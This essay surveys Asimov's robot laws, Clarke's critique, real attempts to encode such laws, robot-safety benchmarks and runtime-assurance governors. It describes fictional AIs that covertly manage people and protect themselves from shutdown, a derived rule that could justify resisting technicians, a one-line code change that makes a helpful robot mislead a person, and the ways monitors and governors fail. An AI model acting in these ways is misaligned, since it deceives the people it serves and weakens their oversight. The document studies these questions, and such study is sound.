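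In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", Susan Calvin explains the danger of removing the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it. The law would allow this because letting go would harm nobody. The robot could then change its mind and let the weight hit the person, because the shortened law does not cover inaction.

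Calvin's first two tests resemble Powell's walk into the sun. In the first, a weight falls towards a seated man, and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots have to jump up to save him. Nestor 10 does not have to, but it jumps up as well, ten times in a row. In the second, Calvin tells the robots that electric cables in front of them will kill any robot that touches them. She expects the ordinary robots to try to save the man anyway and Nestor 10 to stay seated, but none of them moves. The robots had talked the night before, and one of them, evidently Nestor 10, had pointed out that a robot that died on the way would save nobody.

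The third test relies on the physics Nestor 10 has learned at the base. Calvin keeps the robots apart and tells them that deadly gamma rays will fill the space between them and the person in danger, but has her colleagues use harmless infrared instead. The ordinary robots can detect radiation but cannot identify it, so they stay where they are. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared, assumes the others will too, and gets up to imitate them. When Calvin calls it out, it tries to attack her, and the physicist destroys it with real gamma rays.

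An ordinary robot might also have taken "go lose yourself" literally, but a person in danger would have brought it out of hiding. When the government removed half of the First Law, it removed the only rule that outranked a bad order. Clarke also concludes that people would need a way to check that every robot has the complete laws. This is harder at the research base because the manufacturer deliberately left off the serial numbers for secrecy.

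Calvin's explanation is that robots resent taking orders from people they consider inferior, and that without the First Law a robot would kill the first person who gave it an order. Bogert calls this her "Frankenstein complex". In her account, the laws hold back a grievance that Nestor 10 already has, whereas Speedy seems to have no purposes except the ones its laws and orders give it. The falling-weight trick is a danger mainly if Calvin is right, because a robot with no wish to hurt anyone would have no reason to let the weight fall.

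### From protecting people to managing them

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four enormous computers, called the Machines, run the world's economy under an unmodified First Law, with one Machine for each region. They have ended war and unemployment, but small errors have started to appear. A canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little, and some workers in China have temporarily lost their jobs. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects these members of ignoring the Machines' advice and plans to outlaw the Society.

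Calvin tells Byerley that the plan will not work. Whenever an executive ignores a Machine's advice, the Machine adds this to its data and can adjust its next answer so that disobeying it produces the intended result. She thinks the errors are deliberate and that the Machines are moving their opponents out of positions where they could do damage. One member of the Society has lost his factory and another has lost control of the canal, but neither is badly hurt. When Byerley asks a Machine to account for one of the errors, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that the explanation would make people unhappy, which the First Law forbids.

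No one in this story disobeys an order. The Machines only make recommendations, which would put them at step 4 on the ten-step ladder of automation, where people still make the decisions. But the Machines have already taken people's choices into account, so being able to choose gives people little control. No one can inspect the Machines' reasoning either, because each Machine is the product of ten generations of computers that designed their successors.

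The Machines' self-preservation has also moved from the Third Law to the First, so it now outranks obedience. Calvin reasons that because the Machines serve all of humanity, the First Law forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Destroying them would wreck the economy and harm humanity, so they must protect themselves first. A robot could already resist dismantling if its loss would endanger someone, but this minor exception now covers any attempt to shut the Machines down.

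Byerley finds this horrible, and Calvin suggests it may be wonderful. She argues that humanity never controlled its own future anyway, since wars, weather and economic forces always decided it. This argument is weak because people could at least try to understand and resist those forces, while the Machines can anticipate resistance and hide what they are doing.

Asimov named the idea 35 years later in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where two robots, Daneel and Giskard, arrive at a Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. It ranks above the other three, so a robot may injure one person to protect humanity. The robots work out this law themselves, partly by noticing that designers can change what the existing laws mean by changing the definitions in a robot's brain. Of all Asimov's robots, these two come closest to giving themselves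 the law in Kant's sense, although they could reply that they have only understood the First Law better.

Calvin had already accepted a smaller version of this trade in "Evidence" (1946). If a madman were about to burn down a house with people inside, she says, a robot would kill him if it could find no other way to stop him, and might go mad afterwards. That robot can see both the madman and the house, but a character in *Robots and Empire* objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. The robots decide that they can judge such injuries better than anyone else. Later they decide that choosing between groups of people is not enough and that they must "shape" those groups. Giskard acts on the new law, and uncertainty about whether he was right destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that robots could never decide in practice what would injure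 humanity.

### Whose safety and whose orders

The Machines widen the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. A designer can also narrow it by changing the robot's definition of "human". On Asimov's planet Solaria, people teach their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human, so a robot can kill a foreigner without breaking any law. Clarke points out that a designer could use skin colour or height in the same way.

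Robots may also decide for themselves whom to obey. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots consider whether they must obey a child, a criminal or a decent person who does not understand the consequences of an order. They conclude that they should obey whoever is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, regardless of physical form. Each then recognises the other as the fittest human being it knows, so command passes from people to robots without any robot breaking the laws.

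Even if everyone agreed on who is human, the laws would give an owner's orders no more weight than a stranger's. Clarke describes this as egalitarian and contrasts it with ordinary computer systems, which organisations design for their own benefit. This equality would also make a robot easy to steal. He notes that an intruder might disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait, and that someone could try to force a robot to hurt another person by threatening suicide if it refused. The suicide threat uses the First Law to give an order, so a protective robot would be most useful to whoever was most willing to do harm.

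A robot can also become a weapon without knowing it. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), someone has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it. Neither robot knows the milk is poisoned, and the person who drinks it dies. A character complains that the First Law should forbid a robot to do anything that "to its knowledge" would injure a human being. That wording is more accurate but offers less protection, because anyone who can split a crime into innocent-looking steps can get round it.

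### The laws as an engineering specification

Clarke's article, which *Computer* magazine printed in two parts in December 1993 and January 1994, treats Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment on whether rules of this kind could reliably control real machines. In "Risk" (1955), a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because the robot is much stronger than a person, and ruins an expensive experiment. Even a rescue requires judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The nursemaid robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a child when it snatches her from the path of a tractor, but failing to act would have been worse.

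Clarke then tries to write down the rules that Asimov's robots seem to follow. He adds a "Meta-Law" that a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions, and a "Procreation Law" that forbids a robot from helping to build another that is free of them. Robots also need a rule telling them to do the jobs they were made for, or someone would have to keep giving them instructions. If some robots supervise others, they need further rules about obeying and protecting the supervisor. The resulting list is much longer than Asimov's, and Clarke says even this would not always produce the right behaviour.

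He also worries about robots that outlive their makers' values. If the effects of a rule are spread throughout a system, people may be unable to find and replace the rule when their views change. He adds that the Third Law would make robots resist being destroyed, but this contradicts his own account of the laws, in which an order to submit outranks self-preservation. Only robots that believed people needed them, like the Machines, would have grounds to resist.

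Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories refute the idea they began with, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories do not support so general a conclusion, because Asimov chose situations in which his laws would go wrong, and these cannot show how often rules would succeed. Clarke is more persuasive on the narrower point that rules depend on what a robot can perceive and understand, and on the people who inspect and maintain it.

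Asimov was aware that his laws could fail, so it is unfair to call him naive for inventing them. In a remark that Clarke quotes, he said there was "just enough ambiguity" in them to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes much of *I, Robot* as exploring what happens when someone changes the strength or order of the rules. Engineers can also use the laws while accepting their flaws. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses them as a test code for a robot "despite their obvious shortcomings".

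This defence leaves out how most of the stories end. Powell can work out where Speedy is stuck, and why, because he knows its laws and roughly how strong they are. Calvin uses the same kind of knowledge to design her tests for Nestor 10. The laws don't prevent failures, but they often let people diagnose and repair them. That advantage disappears in "The Evitable Conflict", where Calvin can only guess what the Machines are doing.

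Later writers have added laws of their own, often as jokes. SFE lists a rule by Tong Enzheng that a robot may not fall in love and one by Harry Harrison that it must reproduce if the other laws allow it. In Nikola Kesarovski's *The Fifth Law of Robotics* (1983), a robot that does not know it is a robot kills a person with a hug, and the new law requires robots to know that they are robots. Terry Pratchett's *Going Postal* (2004) ranks obedience above the ban on harming humans. When a swindler protests that his guard, a clay golem, is not allowed to harm a human being, the golem cites an exception: "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority".

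## Attempts to build robot laws into real machines

Anyone who wants to build a version of Asimov's First Law into a real machine has to specify exactly what counts as harm and how the machine will recognise it, details Asimov could leave out of his stories. In 1994 two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to do this with a planning program. Such a program takes a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

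*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) points out that an ordinary planner accepts any sequence of actions that achieves its goal. For example, a construction robot might fill a pothole but leave its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to free disk space might delete files that nobody can replace.

### A planner that must do no harm

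Weld and Etzioni do not define harm in general. A person lists the conditions that matter, and the planner protects each of them in one of two ways. A "dont-disturb" condition has to survive every step of the plan. If W₀ is the world at the start and Wⱼ is the world after the j-th of n actions, a plan respects dont-disturb(C) when:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n

A "restore" condition only has to hold again in Wₙ, when the plan is finished. If the condition is that the traffic lane is clear, the robot could block the lane with its steamroller while it mended the road, and would plan to clear the lane afterwards. Dont-disturb would make the repair impossible, because the robot could never drive the steamroller into the lane.

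A dont-disturb condition overrides a human order, as the First Law does, but an order overrides a restore condition. If the planner can't find a way to clean up part of the mess, it skips that part and continues. Whoever writes the conditions therefore has to decide which concern safety and which concern only tidiness, and could easily misclassify a steamroller on a highway.

Before the planner adds an action, it checks whether the action would break a dont-disturb condition. Suppose the agent may not delete any file without a copy on tape, and it is considering deleting a research paper to free space. If the paper were already gone, the action would change nothing and the planner could allow it. If deletion did damage only in certain circumstances, the planner could prevent those circumstances. Neither is true here, so the agent can either copy the paper to tape first or drop the action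 and look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order.

An advantage of these rules over Asimov's is that they cannot conflict with one another. They forbid the planner only from making things worse, so it can always obey all of them by doing nothing. But they also leave out the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. If a child is already standing in the road when the robot starts work, a rule against putting children in the road does not require the robot to help.

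Weld and Etzioni considered adding the missing half, a duty to prevent harm, which they call vigilance. Computers already had a primitive form of it when they asked users to confirm that they wanted to delete all their files. Weld and Etzioni expected people to find anything stronger extremely annoying. They also feared that an agent with incomplete information would refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it might prevent. A more capable vigilant agent might resemble Williamson's humanoids.

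The method also assumes that the planner knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that only its own actions change anything, and that each action has a predictable effect. These assumptions roughly hold for files on a computer with little other activity, but they clearly fail on a highway. Weld and Etzioni presented their work as a call to arms and ended by asking how to relax these assumptions.

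### Laws for the people who deploy robots

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, a systems engineer, took a different approach in 2009. Robots of the time could not reliably recognise a human being, let alone work out what that person intended, so a law about harming humans gave them little they could follow. A robot was also legally a product, which meant that its maker or owner had to answer for what it did. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics* (2009), a press release about the proposal, Woods complains that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot". The two engineers proposed three replacement laws:

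1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to others and keeps to the first two laws.

Nobody could build Murphy and Woods's first law into a robot, because it binds the people who design and use the machine. Their second law addresses Clarke's criticism that, under Asimov's laws, a thief can command a robot as easily as its owner can. Under this law, a robot might ignore a hacker and ask a stranger to have a superior confirm an order.

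The third law links a robot's self-protection to handing control to a person. A robot that loses its radio link should have a sensible default, such as stopping or going home, and a robot nearing the limits of its abilities should let a person take over before it reaches them. Sometimes the robot should keep control, since a person may be too slow to react. On this view, engineers who give a robot more independence must also make it better at working with people, though the term "full autonomy" suggests nearly the opposite.

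*Bridging the Ethical Gap*, a 2016 reply, objects that these laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. The objection seems wrong about the first law but has some force against the second. Under the second law, a robot has to judge each person's role and the appropriate response, and it will treat an intruder who can pass for the owner as the owner.

### A robot that predicts the fall

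Alan Winfield's group in Bristol did build something like the First Law into a robot. The design in Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), *Towards an Ethical Robot*, relies on a "consequence engine", a simulation that the robot runs to see what would follow from each thing it might do next. Imagine a person walking towards a hole with a robot nearby. The robot gives each outcome a danger score from 0, which is safe, to 10, which is fatal:

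| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. A robot programmed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still, but this one turns right and bumps into the person. It breaks the first half of Asimov's First Law a little to keep the second half.

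The experiment used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. A second, called H, stood in for the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. A tracking system told A where both robots were. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for A, projecting ten seconds ahead. When the simulation showed H heading into the hole, moves that took A towards H scored higher. A then drove into H's path, and H's own obstacle avoidance turned it away.

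In the first trial, A was alone and steered round the hole to its goal every time. In the second, it also had to protect H. In every run, it left its route, intercepted H and then went on to its goal.

The third trial added a second stand-in human, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole, facing it. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both three times, and neither 14 times.

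In a typical failure, A tried to reach both robots and got to neither in time. Its rule gave it no reason to prefer one, and because the simulation restarted every half second, nothing committed A to the robot it first turned towards. Its successes came from small variations in where and when the robots started, which sometimes made the danger to one show up first. A was caught between two applications of the same law, unlike Speedy, which circled the selenium pool because two different laws balanced.

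Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. That is a good reason to consult others before programming a robot to prefer children to adults, but a weaker one for leaving A with no rule at all, since saving either robot is better than saving neither. A random choice, which Clarke had already suggested for Speedy, would have been enough.

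On his blog, Winfield (2014) wrote that the robot "appears to implement Asimov's first and third laws". It has no Second Law because it takes no orders. He called it "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. The experiment was also easier for A than a street would be. Its programmers had put the hole into its simulation, and A assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which was nearly true.

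Simulation lets a robot estimate the consequences of an action, but it is much harder to see how to build one that acts from duty or virtue, as Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* points out. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions are fairly close to duties because no benefit can outweigh them, but a person has to write each one.

### One changed line

Winfield later helped show that a protective robot differs little from a harmful one. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an experiment in which two humanoid Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, play a version of the shell game with two buttons on the floor instead of cups. One button earns a reward and the other a penalty. The red robot stands in for a human and does not know which is which. The blue robot knows, and about once a second it predicts the result of each of five possible actions: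 doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

It then scores where each player would end up. If d is a player's distance in metres from the wrong button, the score is:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a player a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The blue robot's behaviour depends on which score it tries to maximise. The human's score is h, and the robot's own score is r.

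- The ethical robot maximises h. When the human heads for the wrong button, it waves and points to the right one.
- The competitive robot maximises r. It goes to the rewarded button itself, whatever the human does.
- The aggressive robot maximises −h. When the human heads for the right button, it points to the wrong one, and when the human is already making a mistake, it does nothing.

The ethical and aggressive robots differ by only one line of code. The aggressive robot gains nothing from the human's loss. It uses the same knowledge that the ethical robot uses to help, including the fact that the human follows its advice.

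The change is so small partly because the game is so simple. The human has one interest, measured by one number, and a minus sign reverses it. The programmers did not have to remove anything, unlike in the case of Nestor 10, which became dangerous when it lost half a law. A robot with many separate rules might be harder to corrupt. Still, a robot that can protect people has to know what would hurt them, and it is hard to see how a designer could supply that knowledge in a form that could not also be used to harm them.

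Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse needs legislation. They also claimed that without such laws, ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. The experiment does not establish this, because somebody who wants a harmful robot can build one without starting from a helpful one. There was also little practical experience to judge by. In a later article, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

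### Laws written in English

When roboticists were asked in 2009 why they did not build Asimov's laws into their machines, they answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" That answer is out of date, because language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now direct robots and take instructions in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) mentions the remark and describes what has become possible at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

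A robot constitution is a list of rules that the model reads before anything else about its task. The model can then check instructions against the list. In one example, a robot chef with a customer waiting is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model answers that this would break the constitution's rule about fire hazards and suggests turning off the stove first. A person can read such rules and change them without reprogramming the robot, which nobody could do with a positronic brain. But because the rules are only text, they influence the model's answers and do not physically prevent anything.

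People wrote earlier robot constitutions by hand and could not foresee every accident. Sermanet and colleagues had models write the rules from examples. They took photographs of homes and offices, asked one model to suggest something dangerous to add, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and had another model draw it in. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers also took cases from hospital injury reports. To improve a rule, a model searched for situations in which the rule would give the wrong result, then amended it. In one case this raised a constitution's agreement with human judgment from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

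The same material became the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model and a panel of people agree about what a robot should not do. The best constitution reached 84.3 per cent agreement, higher than any written by people and higher than using none. A short constitution of general principles relies on the model being well aligned, while a long, detailed one holds up better when somebody has tampered with the model. The paper does not recommend one constitution for everybody, because laws and customs differ.

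### Testing models on science fiction

A companion project, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), took its dilemmas from stories. A language model listed films, novels, television programmes and some scientific books in which a robot or AI makes an important decision. For each of 824 works, the model described the scene, the machine's decision and some better or worse alternatives, producing 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. One question puts the model in HAL's position as the surviving astronaut asks to come back in. HAL shuts him out for good, and the alternatives include opening the airlock and explaining the mission.

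The fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgment 21.2 per cent of the time. A current language model agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when given a constitution generated from other stories in the collection. When the prompt was written to lead the model astray, agreement fell to 23.3 per cent without a constitution but only to 92.3 per cent with one. This last result is the most useful because it suggests that a written rule can still improve a model's decisions when the person giving the orders is malicious.

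The contrast with fiction means less than it appears to. A machine in a story gets a single score for what it did, whereas the language model judges whether each answer on a list is acceptable. The figure of 21.2 per cent also mainly reflects novelists' need for something to go wrong in the plot.

The human part of the test is also small. People labelled 264 answers to 51 questions, and only answers they agreed on counted, which excluded the dilemmas that divide people. The model generated the scenes from memory rather than from the works themselves, and some are wrong. In one, Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues reply that an invented dilemma can test a model just as well as a remembered one. That is true, but it means the benchmark is based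 on a language model's version of science fiction.

The source stories also influence the rules. The model derived this one from *R.U.R.*: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Asimov's laws allow no such exception, and a robot that regarded being switched off as being killed, as Sheckley's watchbirds did, could use it to justify fighting off a technician. The software assembled a constitution of 128 rules, accepting only about 6 per cent of the candidates it considered and rejecting 579 as ethically faulty. The paper says its results are for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

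### From choosing answers to doing the work

All of these scores measure a model's answers about a situation, but a robot may recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes two tests that show this gap. In SafeAgentBench, which asks robot-controlling agents to plan household-style tasks, the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10 per cent of the plainly hazardous ones. In AgentSafe, which takes its framework from Asimov's Three Laws, many agents noticed a hazard but failed to plan around it.

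Google DeepMind's own tests have moved in the same direction. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which covers everyday physical knowledge, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released in July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 family, in which one model plans and supervises while another moves the robot's limbs. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new benchmark measures whether the supervising model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help in this way is close to what Murphy and Woods wanted, and none of Asimov's laws requires it.

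Parada's announcement gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, but it says that the supervising model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is the company's safest robotics model so far. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. According to Google's figures, tabulated in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), the model scored 97.9 per cent on following safety instructions, up from 47.2 per cent for the previous version, and 93.0 per cent on detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1 per cent. These are large gains in a few months, but an error rate of 7 per cent is high for a machine that works beside people all day. The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids its use in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

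Tests on physical robots are still few. *LEASH* (2026) introduced RoboRisk in November, with 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on real machines. *LEASH* also gives the planning model a safety policy and has three separate gates apply the same policy, so that safety does not depend on the model alone.

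## Safety devices that overrule the robot

A governor is a separate device or program that checks what the robot is about to do and can block or replace the action. It does not depend on the robot to apply the rules, as a constitution does, or on a person to press a button, as an emergency stop does. Its designer has to decide what it should check and what it should do when an action fails the check, and storytellers have mostly written about designers who chose badly.

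### Three fictional designs

A security guard that privately calls itself Murderbot narrates *All Systems Red* (Wells, 2017). It is a "construct", part machine and part cloned human tissue. The company that owns it rents it out to survey teams on other planets. Its governor module punishes disobedience with pain. K. Eason's *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) quotes Murderbot comparing this to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out". Even shouting at a client or going more than 100 metres from the nearest one can trigger the module.

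Murderbot disabled its governor module about four years before the story begins. It says it could have become a mass murderer but discovered the entertainment channels instead. It keeps doing its job. When an enormous animal bursts out of the ground and seizes a scientist, Murderbot drags her from the animal's mouth and takes her place there, ignoring a rapid series of commands from the module.

The makers of Wells's governor module assumed that the danger would come from the construct's own wishes, yet the module controls only its actions. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, point out that a governor could also step in earlier, when a machine thinks of an action or comes to prefer it. In *Artificial Condition* (2018), another construct wants to kill its owner, who knows this and relies on the module for protection. The construct cannot kill its owner, but it can still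 ask Murderbot for help.

Murderbot once killed 57 people at a mine. Its governor was still working when the trouble started, which was caused by malicious software that had spread through the mine's security system. In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), a control system orders Murderbot to stay where it is while a worker is about to die in a mine shaft. Murderbot can save the worker only because its governor no longer works. A governor is no better than the orders it enforces, and Slocombe and Dennis note that another company in the series uses its constructs to commit murder.

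The hidden directive in *RoboCop* (1987) has a similar flaw. Omni Consumer Products, the company that runs Detroit's police, turns a dead officer into a cyborg with directives to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A fourth, classified directive forbids him to act against the company's executives, and it disables him when he tries to arrest Dick Jones, a senior executive who has had a colleague murdered. When Jones later takes the company's chairman hostage, the chairman fires him, so the directive no longer applies and RoboCop shoots Jones.

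The directive is fairly well engineered. It checks a simple condition, acts in time and gives RoboCop no way to dispute it. An engineer testing it against its specification would find no fault. But the specification protects the owner from the police, and because it is secret, the public that RoboCop supposedly serves cannot object.

In *Blade Runner* (1982), the Tyrell Corporation gives its replicants, bioengineered workers for space colonies, a lifespan of four years. Their designers expect them to develop emotions with experience and want them dead before that happens. Nobody has to judge what a particular replicant is doing, whereas in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) a police force has to notice when a machine is developing too far. But the limit works only if replicants cannot become dangerous within four years. Six of them escape, kill 23 people and head for Earth, where their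 leader, Roy Batty, demands a longer life from the corporation's head, Eldon Tyrell, learns that it is impossible and kills him. The safeguard thus gives Roy a motive to rebel. In the sequel, *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), a later manufacturer sells replicants that have no fixed lifespan and cannot disobey, so the restraint is again inside the machine.

### A simple program that checks a complex one

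Engineers' governors mostly monitor quantities such as speed and distance. They take over the controls when the machine gets too close to danger, but do not punish it. Engineers call this runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the machine is running. A well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Tanya Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

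Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow sorting program works but cannot prove it for a fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or change any items. A checker then reads through the result once. If the list is in order and arrived on time, the system uses it; otherwise the slow program sorts it. The answer is always correct, even if the fast program is badly written, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

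Moving machines are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is right. A monitor can still check whether the machine would be recoverable afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and give the rest "the benefit of doubt". The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its second controller uses rules from the older Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range the old one could handle.

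The complex part can also be a person. A patient recovering from surgery can press a button for more morphine. Engineers cannot verify that the patient will use the button safely, so the pump has to keep the dose safe however often the patient presses it.

### The last safe moment

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states in which no rule is yet broken from a smaller safe set, S, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine from ever breaking one. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it, so it is outside S.

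Let x be the machine's present state, u the command that the main controller wants to give, and F(x, u) the state that would follow. The monitor applies one rule:

- If F(x, u) is in S, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

If the machine starts in S, it never leaves, because every command that the monitor allows keeps it there, and so does the backup, by the definition of S. The proof holds for any main controller, including a neural network, a tired driver or a fully autonomous robot, provided that F describes the machine accurately and the sensors report x correctly. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup, and that the backup must run on time.

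For a warehouse robot, the backup may be just the brakes. Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.4 m before the brakes engage and another 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. If a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they cover 1.92 m in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop. The monitor therefore has to act by the time the two are 3.32 m apart.

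In general, if v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, b its braking rate and w the person's walking speed, the monitor must act at a distance of:

D = vt + v²/(2b) + w(t + v/b)

| Case | Robot travels | Time to stop | Person walks | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, good brakes | 1.40 m | 1.20 s | 1.92 m | 3.32 m |
| 2 m/s, brakes a fifth weaker | 1.65 m | 1.45 s | 2.32 m | 3.97 m |
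| 1 m/s, good brakes | 0.45 m | 0.70 s | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |

If the monitor triggers the stop at exactly 3.32 m, the robot comes to rest just as the person reaches it, so worn brakes would make it stop too late. The monitor's timing might do the same. If it checks ten times a second, the robot and the person can come 0.36 m closer between checks, so a monitor that measures 3.5 m and waits could next measure 3.14 m. Triggering the stop at 4 m would cover either problem, but not both at once.

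### False alarms and missed dangers

A larger margin also makes the robot stop more often for people who would not have collided with it. If 100 people walk towards the robot, and the distances at which they would step aside are spread evenly between 2 and 6 m, a monitor that acts at 3.32 m stops the robot for the 33 who have not yet moved, and one that acts at 4 m stops it for 50. Halving the robot's speed would let the monitor act at 1.57 m and avoid all these stops, but deliveries would take twice as long.

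How much this matters depends on the consequences of a needless stop. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter aircraft. The lift's designers can accept many false alarms, because a door that reopens for nobody is a small nuisance compared with one that closes on somebody. Fighter pilots are much less tolerant of them. The F-16 has a governor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which levels the wings and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

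In a 1995 study, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system could wait before taking over. They decided that an intervention does not count as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The requirements for the system were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it put the system's main purpose last.

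In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

F-16 pilots can interrupt the system or switch it off, and this made them trust it more. A robot's main controller should have no such option, because the governor is there to restrain it. The people responsible for the robot have to make any choice about the margin.

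A weak backup can also cause needless interventions. If engineers can prove that the backup recovers the robot from only a few situations, the monitor has to keep the robot within those few, even when others are harmless. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) tackles this for mobile robots by giving the monitor several backups to choose from and working out the safe region for the robot's current circumstances. The system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned to drive by imitation.

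Another remedy is to correct the command instead of switching to a backup. A filter does this by selecting the safe command closest to the main controller's, so the robot might slow down a little where a Simplex monitor would make it brake hard. The sources disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues say that a machine with a backup can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers, while Jäger and colleagues attribute the same problem to filters.

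### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a governor for military robots that would enforce the laws of war. As Slocombe and Dennis describe it, a separate targeting system suggests targets, and the governor vetoes any that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid, such as a religious site. If the governor permits a target, it chooses among the available weapons, attack patterns and release positions to limit harm to bystanders, and checks that the expected harm is proportionate. One part of the governor assesses what an attack would do, and another determines whether the rules forbid it.

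Later researchers have expanded what governors can do. One design, which builds on Winfield's robot that simulates a person's fall, can make the planner generate more options when none of the existing ones is safe enough.

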